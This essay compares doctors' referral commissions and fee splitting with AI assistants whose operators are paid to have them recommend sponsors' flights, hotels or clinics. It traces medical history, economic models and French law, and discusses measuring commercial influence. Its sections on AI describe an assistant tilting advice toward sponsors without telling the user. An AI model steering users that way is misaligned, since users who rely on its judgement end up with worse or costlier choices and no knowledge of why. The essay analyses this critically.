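# Referral commissions in medicine and AI assistants paid to steer users: can disclosure rules work?

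## When is an AI assistant in the position of a doctor paid for referrals?

A referral commission is a payment to an adviser for sending a client to a particular provider or product. Some doctors have taken such payments from surgeons, laboratories and hospitals, and mortgage and insurance brokers commonly earn their living from commissions. An AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language, can now be the adviser. People ask it which flight to book or which clinic to try, and the company behind it can take money from the firms it names. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which nearly half of interactions with AI assistants were requests for information or practical guidance.

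An AI assistant is in the position of a doctor paid for referrals when the user relies on its judgement, a third party pays the company that runs it for what the assistant recommends or the user then buys, and that money can change the assistant's answer. Much of what is called AI advertising does not meet the last condition.

### Advice that the client cannot check

Buyers can't judge some services before or even after buying them, because the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Economists call these credence goods, a category that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs only an adjustment to its motor. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the owner can't tell that an adjustment would have been enough. Similarly, a taxi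 passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell whether the driver took a needlessly long route.

Such cases are common in medicine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this gap if informed patients were harder to sell unnecessary surgery to, but it doesn't prove that operations were needless, because doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in willingness to have surgery.

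A referral is also hard to judge, even after treatment. A patient who recovers well from an operation knows that it worked, but not whether she needed it or whether another surgeon would have done it better or more cheaply. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), reviewing the later research on credence goods, observe that consumers often cannot verify what they received even after consuming it. Patients therefore learn little about bad referrals from experience, unlike diners, who find out fairly quickly that a restaurant is bad.

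One old remedy is to separate the person who advises from the person who sells. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain the division between doctors and pharmacies this way, since a doctor who earns nothing from the drug has no financial reason to overprescribe it. A commission from the pharmacy would give the doctor that reason again, though the two businesses would still look independent to the patient.

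Medical ethics treats a doctor's referral commission as a conflict of interest. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the patient's welfare. The conflict exists even if the income never influences the doctor's judgement. According to the National Academies, it is not enough to examine doctors' decisions and ignore their finances, as doctors sometimes suggest, because most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, those who can may find out only after the damage is done, and many clinical decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on several sides.

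### Matching the roles

In the medical case, a patient asks a doctor whom to see, and a specialist pays the doctor for sending the patient. In the AI case, a user asks an assistant, and a sponsor pays the operator, which is the company that runs the assistant and sets its instructions, whether or not it built the underlying model. The user corresponds to the patient and the sponsor to the specialist. The operator corresponds less closely to the doctor, because the doctor receives the commission and also gives the advice, while the operator receives the commission but a model writes the advice. The model's advice may therefore differ from what the operator asked for.

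In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a company runs a flight-booking assistant and earns a commission on tickets from certain airlines. The company's standing instructions encourage the model to favour those airlines but do not require it to. The sponsored flights cost substantially more than the alternatives, and the traveller does not know all the flights on offer. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) raises the traveller's question of whether the assistant suggested a hotel because it suits the trip or because the company gets a kickback for every mention.

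A kickback, in the mainly American legal sense, is anything of value given to induce or reward a referral or purchase. If it changes the assistant's advice, the result is paid steering. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to measure such a change. They compare two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

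Here x is the sponsor's product, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation. The term do(π) means that someone has intervened in the system on the sponsor's behalf, and do(∅) means that nobody has. Suppose an assistant would name a certain clinic in 20 of 100 similar conversations without a deal, and names it in 60 with one. The commercial influence is then 40 percentage points. The user is in the same position as the car owner, because they see only one answer and can't tell what the assistant would have written without the deal.

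### Four arrangements that people confuse

| Arrangement | With a doctor | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ad | A clinic rents poster space in the waiting room | A clinic's ad appears below an answer that it did not affect |
| Disclosed commission | The doctor recommends a clinic and tells the patient that it pays for referrals | The assistant recommends a clinic and tells the user that the operator earns from the booking |
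| Undisclosed commission | The doctor recommends the clinic and keeps quiet about the money | The assistant recommends the clinic and the user learns nothing of the deal |
| Self-referral | The doctor sends the patient to a scanning centre that she partly owns | The assistant recommends the operator's own shop or booking service |

Only the two commission arrangements come close to fee splitting, in which one professional pays another for a referral out of the fee the patient is charged. The medical profession was already denouncing this practice in the first half of the twentieth century. The American Medical Association (AMA) now uses the term more broadly. *Fee splitting*, an opinion in the AMA's code of ethics, counts any payment solely for referring a patient as fee splitting and therefore unethical. It also prohibits doctors from taking money for prescribing a specific drug, product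 or service. The opinion makes no exception for payments that the patient knows about. That position is defensible, since a doctor who tells the patient about a commission still has the same reason to earn it.

A clinic that buys a separate ad, such as a poster, pays for a chance to get the patient's attention but doesn't influence the doctor's judgement. The patient can ignore the poster and still get honest advice in the consulting room. The same is true of an ad under an assistant's answer, as long as the user would have received the same answer without it. In Qiu and Mei's terms, the commercial influence on the answer is then zero. Whether this condition holds depends on how the system works and can't be determined from the page layout. An operator could put a clearly labelled ad at the bottom of the screen and also tilt the text above it towards the advertised product. There would then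 be an undisclosed commission as well as a visible ad. According to Qiu and Mei, the major systems documented by May 2026 did keep ads visibly separate from answers.

One can object to paid steering without objecting to all advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI companies that sell both ads and subscriptions, allows for sponsored comparisons that favour a product less suited to the user. In the same model, advertising revenue can also make it profitable to offer a useful service to people whom a subscription-only company would not serve.

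Self-referral creates a real conflict of interest, but the adviser gains through ownership rather than payment from an outsider. The AMA treats it more leniently than fee splitting. Its *Physician self-referral* discourages doctors from sending patients to outside facilities in which they have a stake, but permits some such arrangements on conditions, including that the doctor's benefit not depend on the volume of referrals and that the doctor disclose the stake and tell the patient about alternatives. Qiu and Mei draw a similar line for AI. They assign paid advertising to disclosure rules and a platform's favouring of its own products to antitrust enforcement. They treat manipulation of the assistant by outsiders, without the operator's cooperation, as a separate security problem.

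### Two clinics and a $300 commission

Suppose a patient needs a minor operation that two clinics offer. Clinic B is worth $200 less to the patient than clinic A, once price, quality and convenience are counted in dollars. Clinic B pays the adviser a $300 commission, 15% of its $2,000 bill, while clinic A pays nothing.

An adviser who cares about the client as well as the money will set one against the other. Let alpha be the weight that the adviser puts on each dollar the client loses. The adviser recommends B whenever

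commission > alpha × client's loss.

With an alpha of 1, the comparison is $300 against $200, and the patient goes to B. With an alpha of 2, it is $300 against $400, and the patient goes to A. The advice changes at an alpha of 1.5.

An adviser with an alpha of 1 values a client's dollar exactly as much as his own, so he is not especially greedy. He still sends the client to the worse clinic, because the $300 commission comes from somebody else. Clinic B can also sway an adviser with an alpha of 2 by raising its rate above 20%, which makes the commission more than $400.

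The rule is a simple case of a model of doctors and financial advisers in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011). The paper gives three reasons an adviser might care whether the product suits the client: a penalty for bad advice, fear of losing a licence or future business, and professional concern for the client's well-being. Alpha in the clinic example represents the third reason, but a fine or a lost reputation would influence the adviser in the same direction.

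Their model also covers the more usual situation in which the adviser is unsure. Let q be the adviser's estimate of the probability that A is the better match, and suppose the wrong clinic, whichever it is, costs the client $200. The adviser recommends A only if q is at least

q* = 1/2 − (f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>) / 2w,

where f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are the two commissions and w is the strength of the adviser's concern, here alpha times $200. Without commissions the cutoff is one half, and the client goes wherever the odds are better. Now put in clinic B's $300 and an alpha of 2. The cutoff rises to 0.875. The same adviser who refused to send a patient to a plainly worse clinic will send her to B when A is 80% likely to be better. Most of the damage would then fall among the close calls, where a doctor can always give a respectable reason for the choice.

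In this model, the difference between the commissions steers the adviser. If clinic A also paid $300, the two payments would cancel out and the patient would go to the better clinic. But Inderst and Ottaviani's main model leaves out the option of advising the client to buy nothing, and an adviser who would receive $300 from either clinic has a reason to conclude that an operation is needed. They credit a 1979 model by Mark Pauly with a version of this point, that generalists who collect kickbacks may refer too many patients.

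Pauly also saw a case for fee splitting, which Inderst and Ottaviani develop. If clinic B could do the operation for $500 less than clinic A, sending the patient there would save more than the $200 the patient loses, and a commission gives the adviser a reason to take that saving into account. Inderst and Ottaviani find that commissions can improve efficiency if they are not too high. But the patient is still $200 worse off unless clinic B passes on some of the saving.

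Suppose a user instead describes the complaint to an AI assistant and asks where to go. The assistant's operator earns $300 from clinic B for each patient who books and has no agreement with clinic A. The assistant recommends B if the system as a whole behaves as though alpha were 1, and A if it behaves as though alpha were 2. When it recommends B, the user reads a fluent paragraph about the clinic's short waiting times and friendly staff, and everything in that paragraph may be true.

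Alpha is harder to attribute here, because it could reflect the operator, which may fear fines or losing users, or the model, which has whatever tendencies its training produced. Wu and colleagues describe the model's side with two weights, one on the user's benefit and one on the company's, and the ratio between them plays roughly the same role as alpha. They also divide the price by the user's wealth, so $200 counts for more when the user is poor.

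An operator might not notice its alpha falling. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for commission steering by AI travel agents, points out that companies usually test such systems by comparing how many customers book. Those figures count a traveller steered to a badly matched hotel for its higher commission the same as one who books a better match. An operator that kept whichever wording sold more could therefore drift into paid steering without anyone deciding to.

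### How disclosure might help

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) note in *The Limits of Transparency* that rules on conflicts of interest nearly always include disclosure, and that some require nothing else. Disclosure might work in three ways.

The client might give the advice less weight. A patient who learns of the $300 can ask the doctor about clinic A, or ask another doctor. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, clients who can see a commission rise will pay less for the product it promotes, so the sellers (here, the clinics) offer smaller commissions.

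Disclosure might make the adviser behave better. Loewenstein and colleagues reason that advisers who want people to value their advice should avoid conflicts they would have to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein stress that this depends on the adviser being able to avoid the conflict. A doctor can turn down clinic B's money and an operator can turn down a sponsor's, but a model working under the operator's instructions cannot refuse the deal.

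Outsiders might be able to monitor conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest and Medical Practice*, another chapter of the 2009 report, describes a 2008 federal rule that required American doctors to tell patients about their ownership stakes in hospitals, and a 2009 proposal by a commission advising Congress that hospitals report such stakes for publication on a website. A public register is of little use to a patient about to make a decision, who is better served by a notice, but a journalist, an insurer or a regulator could compare the register with thousands of referrals to see where they went. For an AI assistant, the notice would be a sponsorship label on the recommendation, and the register would be a published list of the operator's deals, which a researcher could compare with the assistant's answers to the same question asked many times.

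## How did secret referral payments arise in medicine, and did they change care?

By the end of the nineteenth century, fee splitting was a public scandal in American medicine. *Commissions*, a British article of December 1898, described American practitioners who, when a patient needed an operation, looked for the specialist who would pay them most. The New York *Medical Record* called this "bargain counter" surgery, and its editors thought it must exist because they had heard of it from so many different people. According to *Fees and Secret Commissions in Medical Practice* (1906), T. H. Halstead made a similar charge when he left the presidency of the Syracuse Academy of Medicine, accusing some American consultants of giving family doctors part of the fee.

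Doctors usually blamed the French for secret referral payments. In *Dividing Professional Fees*, a talk to the medical society of Erie County, New York, Mann (1910) traced the practice to the Paris surgeon Péan, around 1870. Mann also repeated an older story, in which a young surgeon bled Louis XIV and gave part of his fee to the royal physician who had recommended him. In Mann's version the king banished the physician, but in *Selections* (1910), a reprinted editorial, the Council of State voted to put him to death. Because the two versions end differently, the story is poor evidence of how old the practice is.

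### Safer surgery and the family doctor

Antisepsis, anaesthesia and a better understanding of disease transformed surgery between 1880 and 1910, according to *"Four Evils" Plagued Surgical Practice in the Early 20th Century* (Chavez and Angelos, 2024). Surgeons had mostly lanced abscesses, cut out growths and amputated limbs, but now they routinely operated inside the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Yet there was still no clear line between surgeons and other doctors, and a doctor could operate without any special training. General practitioners did most operations, according to the medical magazine Proto (2013), and surgery attracted graduates who wanted money as well as prestige.

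All these surgeons needed patients, and the family doctors had them. Mann told of a young doctor whom three surgeons visited in his first six months of practice. Each offered him a percentage of the fee for any case he brought in. They also sympathised about how hard the early years could be and left a handful of cigars.

Sometimes family doctors demanded the payments. Consulting physicians, who did not operate, told Mann that general practitioners had threatened to stop sending them patients unless they shared their consultation fees. A British article, *The Fees of Practitioner and Consultant* (1920), mentions a surgeon who had lost most of his livelihood through war service and faced ruin if he refused to split fees in secret. The patient was in the same position whether the surgeon offered the payment or the family doctor demanded it.

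Mann thought that the safety of modern surgery had made the abuse possible. Surgeons could open a hundred abdomens in a row without a death, so an unscrupulous one could skip the careful diagnosis and look for the trouble during the operation. If he found nothing wrong, the patient would probably recover anyway, with a scar and her money gone, and might thank him for saving her life. When surgery was more dangerous, a needless operation was more likely to end in a death that somebody had to explain.

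Lord (1911), in *The Secret Commission Evil*, put more weight on specialisation. Specialists competed hard for special rewards, and the profession had not yet worked out how they should deal with family doctors. Mann added an economic depression and a surplus of doctors as causes. He rejected the claim that medical schools had caused the surplus, because cities without a medical school had just as many surplus doctors and just as much fee splitting.

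Mann also described how the payment harmed patients at each step. The family doctor looked for an excuse for an operation. The surgeon felt obliged to operate even when he saw no need, because contradicting the doctor would embarrass the doctor in front of the family and lose the surgeon future cases. The surgeon charged enough to cover the doctor's share, and the doctor encouraged this by assuring him that the patient could afford it. When the patient got home, the doctor sent his own bill. Mann had inside knowledge of the trade and claimed to have proof against some leading men in Buffalo, but he gave no count of needless operations.

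A Chicago specialist tried to measure how many doctors would agree to such a deal. Posing as a young country doctor in Odell, Illinois, he wrote to 100 surgeons and physicians in Chicago about a wealthy patient. He admitted that he was unsure of the diagnosis and left the matter to them. He asked for the customary 25% commission and promised to bring the patient if they agreed on terms. According to *Selections*, 44 doctors replied and 18 accepted. The specialist had meant to report the results to a local medical society, but the *Chicago Daily Tribune* obtained the letters and printed the acceptances, some from prominent doctors.

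Those 18 were 41% of the doctors who answered and 18% of those who received the letter. The true share of doctors who split fees may be higher than 18%, since a careful fee splitter would be unlikely to give a stranger his consent in writing. It may also be lower than 41%, because doctors who found the offer disgusting may have thrown the letter away. Neither figure measures how many patients went to a worse surgeon because of fee splitting.

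### Was it wrong to share a fee openly?

Defenders of fee splitting reasonably complained that patients paid far more readily for an operation than for a diagnosis, even though a family doctor who recognised an obscure condition in time might do as much to save the patient as the surgeon did. Mann conceded this but thought such cases made up a very small part of a surgeon's practice. He argued that the doctor should demand a proper fee from the patient. If the doctor needed help, the surgeon could tell the patient openly that the bill was for both of them.

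But a payment for work could also disguise a payment for the referral. Mann knew of surgeons who hired the referring doctor to assist at the operation or give the anaesthetic, and paid him far more than the work was worth. This could be worse for the patient than a plain bribe, because an inexperienced man was giving the ether. Other surgeons made no agreement but sent the referring doctor a cheque after the operation. The doctor kept quiet, and word got around. Mann considered this the worst method, and it would also have been the hardest to prove, since nobody had promised anything.

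The American Medical Association's principles, as Mann quoted them in 1910, called it "derogatory to professional character" to pay, solicit or receive a commission for recommending a patient. The rule applied even if the patient knew about the commission. The American Society of Orthodontists had gone further in a resolution of December 1906, reprinted in *Event and Comment*, under which members who paid for referrals faced expulsion. An orthodontist and a general practitioner who treated the same patient also had to bill separately for their own services. Separate bills avoid the problem of the joint fee because no money passes between the two professionals and the patient can see what each charges.

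Others thought the real offence was secrecy. The editorial in *Selections* condemned commissions, but conceded that if doctors made any compact, they should do so openly and with the patient's prior consent. *Topics of Public Interest* reported that New Zealand already made it a crime to advise someone to enter a contract with a third party while taking a reward from the third party "without the knowledge and consent" of the person advised. The American Academy of Family Physicians still uses a similar test, dating from 1952. It counts a division of fees as fee splitting only if it is made without the patient's full knowledge and is intended to influence the choice of doctor or treatment for some reason other than the patient's good.

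A doctor who tells the patient about the split is not fee splitting under the Academy's definition, but the AMA's 1910 rule would have condemned that doctor. The difference matters more because even patients who know about the payment find it hard to judge a referral or act on what they learned.

### The College of Surgeons and the problem of proof

Franklin Martin, a Chicago surgeon and journal editor, founded the American College of Surgeons with several colleagues in 1913. Fee splitting was one of their main concerns, and every new Fellow had to recite a pledge against it. According to the College's *The Evolution of the Fellowship Pledge*, surgeons in 1913 promised to refuse "all secret money trades with consultants and practitioners" and to urge family doctors to collect their payment openly from patients. By 1916 the pledge had changed from a promise to refuse secret deals to a promise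 not to divide fees at all, "either directly or indirectly".

The College's regents later listed four evils in surgery: unjustified operations, ghost surgery, fee splitting and exorbitant fees. Ghost surgery meant that the patient did not know, or had been misled about, who was operating. Mann had already blamed split fees for both needless operations and inflated bills. The College's archives show that needless operations were a serious problem in their own right. In 1929 Rose Climenko, a neurologist's widow who had lost several relatives to surgery, wrote to the regents about a man of 32 who died during an operation for a brain tumour that the autopsy showed he never had. Chavez and Angelos mention no commission in that case, and bad diagnosis and overconfidence could lead to needless surgery without one.

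The College had trouble defining exactly what it was banning. It described fee splitting as refunding any part of the total fee to the surgeon or the referring doctor, and it objected even to a joint bill that listed each doctor's charges separately. Meanwhile, surgery was moving from patients' homes into hospitals, where several doctors might look after one patient. When one Fellow wrote to ask whether his group practice was acting unethically by dividing surgical fees among its members according to their part in the patient's care, the College approved the arrangement.

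That was a sensible answer, but it made the rule harder to apply. A group that pays a doctor to examine the patient and look after her when she goes home is paying for work, but if it pays him the same amount for referring her, it is paying a commission. The bill may look identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to know what the doctor did and what such work was normally worth.

Promises not to split fees achieved little among the doctors of Buffalo. After Mann's talk in February 1910, the county medical society set up a committee that sent twelve questions to about 540 members. Pryor (1911), in *Medical Society of the County of Erie*, reported with some disappointment that 31 replied. The society still published its findings, and according to *The Splitting of Fees* (1911), most of the local profession signed an agreement not to divide fees. By 1918 the city's hospitals were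 requiring their attending staff to sign a pledge that ruled out joint fees as well. *Why Split Fees* (1918) reprinted the pledge and complained that the profession was still suffering from the practice "to a very large extent".

The city's doctors had denounced fee splitting early and signed a promise to stop, but it was still common there seven years later. The *Selections* editorial had predicted this, arguing that medical societies could only disapprove because the deals were secret and nobody could tell who was making them. The surgeon and the family doctor both gained from the arrangement, and the patient, who had a reason to complain, didn't know about it.

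Results were reportedly better at Hot Springs, Arkansas, a health resort on federal land, where doctors had sent touts onto arriving trains to recruit patients. The federal government made it an offence for physicians there to pay or receive commissions. *A Fee-Splitting Law* (1915) declared that this had "entirely eradicated" the practice. The editorial gave no figures and was arguing for similar laws elsewhere, so the claim deserves some caution. Still, touts had to approach strangers in public, so the government could plausibly clear them out more easily than anyone could stop cheques passing between two colleagues in Buffalo.

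### From prohibition to disclosure

In a history of American doctors' financial conflicts of interest since 1890, Rodwin (1992) argues that the profession failed to enforce its early standards and then weakened them. It tolerated the substitutes for fee splitting that appeared from the 1950s, and it replaced clear prohibitions with subjective standards and, more recently, disclosure to patients. Rodwin concludes that voluntary codes and individual doctors' goodwill are inadequate, and that government has to step in.

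The AMA's 1957 principles banned referral commissions outright but set a subjective standard for supplying drugs and appliances. *Doctors' Conflicts of Interest (& Altruism) in the United States and Great Britain* (Miller, 1994), a review of Rodwin's later book on the subject, quotes the relevant section, which told doctors to earn their professional income only from services they had rendered themselves, and neither to pay nor to receive a commission for a referral. The same section let them supply drugs and appliances to their own patients if this was in the patient's best interests. Anyone with a record of a commission could show that a doctor had broken the ban, but to show a breach of the supply rule they would have to prove that the drug was the wrong choice.

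The firm ban was not working well either. The health writer Michael Millenson lists fee splitting among the most common excesses of American doctors in the years after the Second World War.

Doctors also had new ways to profit. Miller points out that until shortly before the middle of the century, they could do little for patients beyond what they did with their own hands, so they had few tests or procedures to order from others. Later technology gave them many, and insurance paid for a growing share. A doctor who part-owned a laboratory could profit from ordering its tests without receiving a commission. Patients whose insurer was paying had less reason to ask whether a test was necessary.

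Rodwin places much of the responsibility on doctors themselves. According to an article on the medical site MDedge, however, a 1975 court interpretation of antitrust law forced the AMA to drop its long-standing rule against doctors earning money from products they prescribe. Antitrust law may well have ended the rule, but the AMA had begun to relax it in 1957, when it allowed doctors to supply drugs themselves.

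The AMA kept its position on commissions. In 1994 its ethics council ruled that doctors could not take a finder's fee for sending patients to a clinical trial, treating the fee like any other referral payment. In 1996 the AMA addressed a less obvious case, in which insurers paid some primary care doctors a fixed sum per patient that also had to cover specialist care. A discount from a specialist left these doctors with more money in their budgets. Some demanded discounts and threatened to send no patients at all, including those on other insurance plans, to specialists who refused.

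The specialist paid no money directly but gave up income in return for referrals. The council called it unethical to restrict the other patients' choices like this. Its judgement is hard to reconcile with a simple story of growing tolerance, and suggests that Rodwin's point about enforcement is the stronger half of his thesis. The AMA could recognise a kickback in a new form, but it was reacting to reports of abuse, and it responded by restating the rule.

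The American College of Surgeons' pledge followed Rodwin's pattern more closely, though late. Until 2004, fellows explicitly promised not to split fees. They now promise to take no part in financial dealings that induce a referral or treatment "for reasons other than the patient's welfare". This covers more schemes than the 1916 wording did, including ones in which no fee is divided, but a surgeon accused of breaking the pledge can reply that he had the patient's welfare in mind.

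### An economist's defence of the kickback

Without a payment for referring a patient, a family doctor around 1900 might have operated on her himself. Critics of fee splitting mostly assumed that he would have sent her to the best surgeon. *The Ethics and Economics of Kickbacks and Fee Splitting* (Pauly, 1979) shows that a payment between doctors can make patients better off, for example by rewarding a doctor for giving up a patient he would otherwise keep.

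Suppose a family doctor would clear $60 by doing an operation himself. A specialist would do it better, leaving the patient $50 better off even after paying the higher fee. If the doctor has an alpha of 1, meaning he values the patient's dollar as much as his own, he operates himself because $60 is more than $50. But if the specialist pays him $20 for the referral, sending her is worth $70 to him, counting her $50 gain, so he refers her and she gets the better operation.

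If the specialist charges $150 for hours that would have brought in $100 from other patients, he has $50 to spare and can afford the $20. Pauly identifies this gap between price and opportunity cost as the reason fee splitting occurs. If fees gave every doctor the same net income per hour, the incentive to split them would disappear.

The defence assumes, among other things, that the family doctor is able and willing to keep the patient. If he cannot operate and would have referred her anyway, the $20 does not help her and can only affect which surgeon he picks.

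Referral payments serve patients only if the surgeon who pays most is also a good choice. Suppose a second surgeon also charges $150 but has no other patients that afternoon. He gives up nothing by operating, so he can draw on the whole $150, and he offers the family doctor $75. The doctor will now prefer him to the specialist, even if the patient ends up a few dollars worse off than if the doctor had treated her himself. Mann had seen in Buffalo that less skilled surgeons needed patients more and would pay a larger percentage. Pauly's gap tends to be widest for surgeons with few patients, including some who lack patients because they are bad surgeons.

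Who bears the cost also matters. If the specialist adds the $20 to his bill, the patient's gain from the referral falls from $50 to $30. The family doctor then compares $20 plus $30 with the $60 he would clear by operating, and does the operation himself. The payment would still persuade a doctor who cared less about the patient's money, but she would be the one paying it. Mann was convinced that surgeons did raise their fees to cover the doctor's share.

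Finally, the example leaves out the temptation, already present with the two clinics, to recommend an operation that the patient does not need.

The defence still holds in the cases that fit it. A general practitioner who keeps patients he can't treat well is a danger to them, and a strict ban on payments does not remove his incentive to keep them. But changing the fees could remove it without a commission. Pauly's alternative is to set fees so that doctors do not gain by choosing one kind of work over another. Mann, who loathed fee splitting, wanted patients to pay family doctors properly for diagnosis. A doctor who earns enough from a good diagnosis has less reason to operate himself or to take a commission for referring the patient.

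### Do the payments change what doctors do?

Most early critics were sure that commissions led to needless surgery, but they relied on cases they had heard about. Prosecutors have since uncovered some striking cases. According to Relias Media, an administrator and surgeons at Pacific Hospital in California faced charges over kickbacks for spinal surgery that involved nearly $600 million in fraudulent claims. Some patients lived hundreds of miles away, closer to other qualified hospitals, and did not know about the payments. Their journeys are hard to explain without the kickbacks. But prosecutors pick the worst cases, so this scheme cannot show how an ordinary commission affects an ordinary referral.

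Research on self-referral covers many more doctors. Rodwin, whom Miller quotes, found that in virtually every major study, doctors with a financial interest in a facility recommended more tests and procedures, or more expensive ones, than doctors without one. Some of this difference may have existed before the investment, because a doctor who expects to order many scans has a good reason to buy a share in a scanner. Ownership also differs from a commission because an owner profits from the whole business, not only from the patients he sends.

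A researcher has to vary the money to separate its effect from the type of doctor who takes it. Lu (2014) did this in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, a study run in Beijing in the summer of 2010. Chinese hospitals sold drugs at a mark-up of up to 15%, and doctors' performance pay often depended on the revenue they brought in. Doctors usually could not share in the profit if the patient bought the drugs elsewhere.

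Lu and an assistant visited doctors at top-rated hospitals, posing as relatives of a patient who lived in another region. Such visits are common in China. They followed a script and presented the same test results each time. In half of the visits they told the doctor that they would buy the medicine at the hospital, and in the other half that the patient would buy it at a local shop. They also varied at random whether they said the patient had government insurance, which gave four groups of 49 visits each.

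One of the two invented patients had slightly raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Guidelines advised against drugs at that level because of the side effects, so a prescription to lower them was a sign of overtreatment.

| Patient | What Lu measured | Doctor could profit | Doctor could not profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | Monthly cost of diabetes and blood pressure drugs | 425 yuan | 325 yuan |
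| Insured | Doctors prescribing the unneeded drug | 64% | 28% |
| Uninsured | Monthly cost of diabetes and blood pressure drugs | 299 yuan | 307 yuan |
| Uninsured | Doctors prescribing the unneeded drug | 40% | 40% |

When doctors stood to profit, the drugs that insured patients needed cost about 100 yuan ($15) more a month, and the share of doctors who prescribed them an unnecessary drug more than doubled. The prospect of profit made almost no difference for uninsured patients.

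Lu's design tests whether doctors prescribed better drugs to insured patients out of generosity, because those patients could afford them. Doctors who could not profit treated insured and uninsured patients much alike, so ability to pay did not matter much by itself. It mattered when the doctor stood to gain, because an uninsured patient might refuse a large bill and leave the doctor with nothing, while an insured patient would probably accept it. In terms of the clinic example, insurance reduced the patient's financial loss, so the doctor's gain could more easily outweigh it, but the patient still had to take unneeded drugs.

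The experiment has some limits. Only one of the two invented patients had the triglyceride problem, so the percentages in the table rest on 25 visits per group. The difference between 64% and 28% is statistically solid, but that between 64% and 40% is weaker. Lu made about half of the visits in person and knew which version she was presenting, although the script and the written test results left little room for influence. The doctors also believed they were treating a stranger who lived far away, and they might have been more careful with a regular patient whose future visits they could lose.

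More importantly for referrals, these doctors profited from their own hospital's sales, and nobody paid them to send a patient elsewhere. Lu acknowledges that drug companies' kickbacks may have added to the incentive, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the hospital's performance pay. Gifts and meals from drug companies are a different kind of incentive, because a doctor keeps them whatever he prescribes next. Like a doctor on commission, Lu's doctors had an income that depended on the decision they were making. The results are therefore good evidence that such a payment can change advice, but weaker evidence of how much a given referral commission would change it.

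Currie and colleagues also sent testers to Chinese doctors to study how they prescribed antibiotics. Their first audit study, published in 2011, examined what happened when patients knew more about the drugs. Lu reports that a second study, in 2012, found that removing the doctor's financial incentive had a stronger effect than increasing the patient's knowledge. That knowledge was about medicine, not the doctor's income, so the study did not directly test disclosure. But it suggests that even a patient who understands the treatment is a fairly weak check on a doctor who profits from it.

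China later removed the mark-up on drugs in public hospitals, which created a natural experiment on a much larger scale. In *Physician-Induced Demand*, Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021) compared hospitals under the new policy with a control group. Relative to the control hospitals, drug expenses fell by 47% but expenses on other services rose by 32%, according to VoxChina's summary of the study, also titled *Physician-Induced Demand*. Expenses combine price and quantity, so patients did not necessarily receive a third more tests and procedures. Fang, Lei and colleagues nevertheless saw the pattern as strong evidence that doctors were creating demand for whatever was profitable.

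*Physician Agency in China* (2019) examines a different rule, which required doctors to reduce drugs as a share of total spending. Doctors met the target by prescribing fewer drugs and ordering more of everything else, so patients and their insurers paid as much in total as before. As in Lu's experiment, this happened only with insured patients.

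## What do Britain, France and the United States forbid, and what do they only disclose?

Britain, France and the United States all condemn paying a doctor for a referral, and under their main national rules, telling the patient about a plain commission does not make it acceptable. In the United States, both the payer and the recipient can go to prison for up to ten years if a federal health programme pays for the treatment. Rodwin's history might suggest that American medicine gave up banning referral commissions and settled for disclosure while Britain and France kept their bans, but the legal differences are less clear-cut.

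The countries differ over whose payments count, which exceptions they allow, and how they treat financial ties that resemble commissions, such as a share in a hospital or a consulting fee from a drug company. Disclosure rules mostly deal with these ties.

### France bans even the offer

The French code of medical ethics has an article titled *Dichotomie*, the French word for fee splitting. The code has more legal force than the AMA's. The profession's national council drafts it, but the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, reviews the draft, the government can change it, and the prime minister signs it (Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, *Code de déontologie médicale et ses commentaires*, 2022). The code dates from 1947 and is now in its fifth version.

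The article, R.4127-22, prohibits doctors from sharing fees "in any form whatsoever" (translation from Petroff Law Firm's *Article R4127-22 of the French Public Health Code*). It also forbids them to offer, request or accept such an arrangement, even if nobody acts on it. The 18 Chicago doctors who agreed by letter to pay the invented country doctor would have broken the French rule when they posted their replies, although the patient did not exist and nobody paid anything. Banning the agreement itself makes a breach easier to prove, because an investigator needs only one letter and no proof of payment.

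The next article, R.4127-23, forbids *compérage*, or collusion, between a doctor and any other person or company. The commentary in the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins' *Article 23 (article R.4127-23 du code de la santé publique)* applies the ban to any illicit understanding that compromises the doctor's independence and the patient's free choice, including deals with touts. Collusion does not require a payment. In a case from 2000, the Conseil d'État ruled that a doctor's habit of certifying and billing for work a dentist had done was enough to establish collusion, whether or not the doctor had profited. That case concerned false billing, but the same reasoning could help establish collusion when a surgeon and a family doctor hide the payments between them.

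In France, article R.4127-24 covers commissions to or from people who are not doctors. It bans any commission "à quelque personne que ce soit" (to anyone at all), and forbids doctors to seek or accept a benefit, in cash or in kind, for a prescription or medical act. *Article 24 (article R.4127-24 du code de la santé publique)*, from the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, also reprints a statute that forbids doctors to take a commission on the drugs or appliances they prescribe. The statute also bans companies whose obvious purpose is to collect such money for doctors, so a doctor can't set up a company to receive the commissions and pay them out as dividends.

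The main exception is for group practices. The Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins' *Article 94 (article R.4127-94 du code de la santé publique)* lets partners share money only if they are all general practitioners or all specialists in the same discipline, so a general practitioner and a cardiologist can't pool their fees. The distinction makes sense because the general practitioner would gain from every patient she referred to the cardiologist, while two cardiologists have less reason to refer patients to each other. The French rule mostly avoids the need to judge what each partner's work was worth, which the American College of Surgeons' approach required. It also leaves room for separate rules on incorporated practices.

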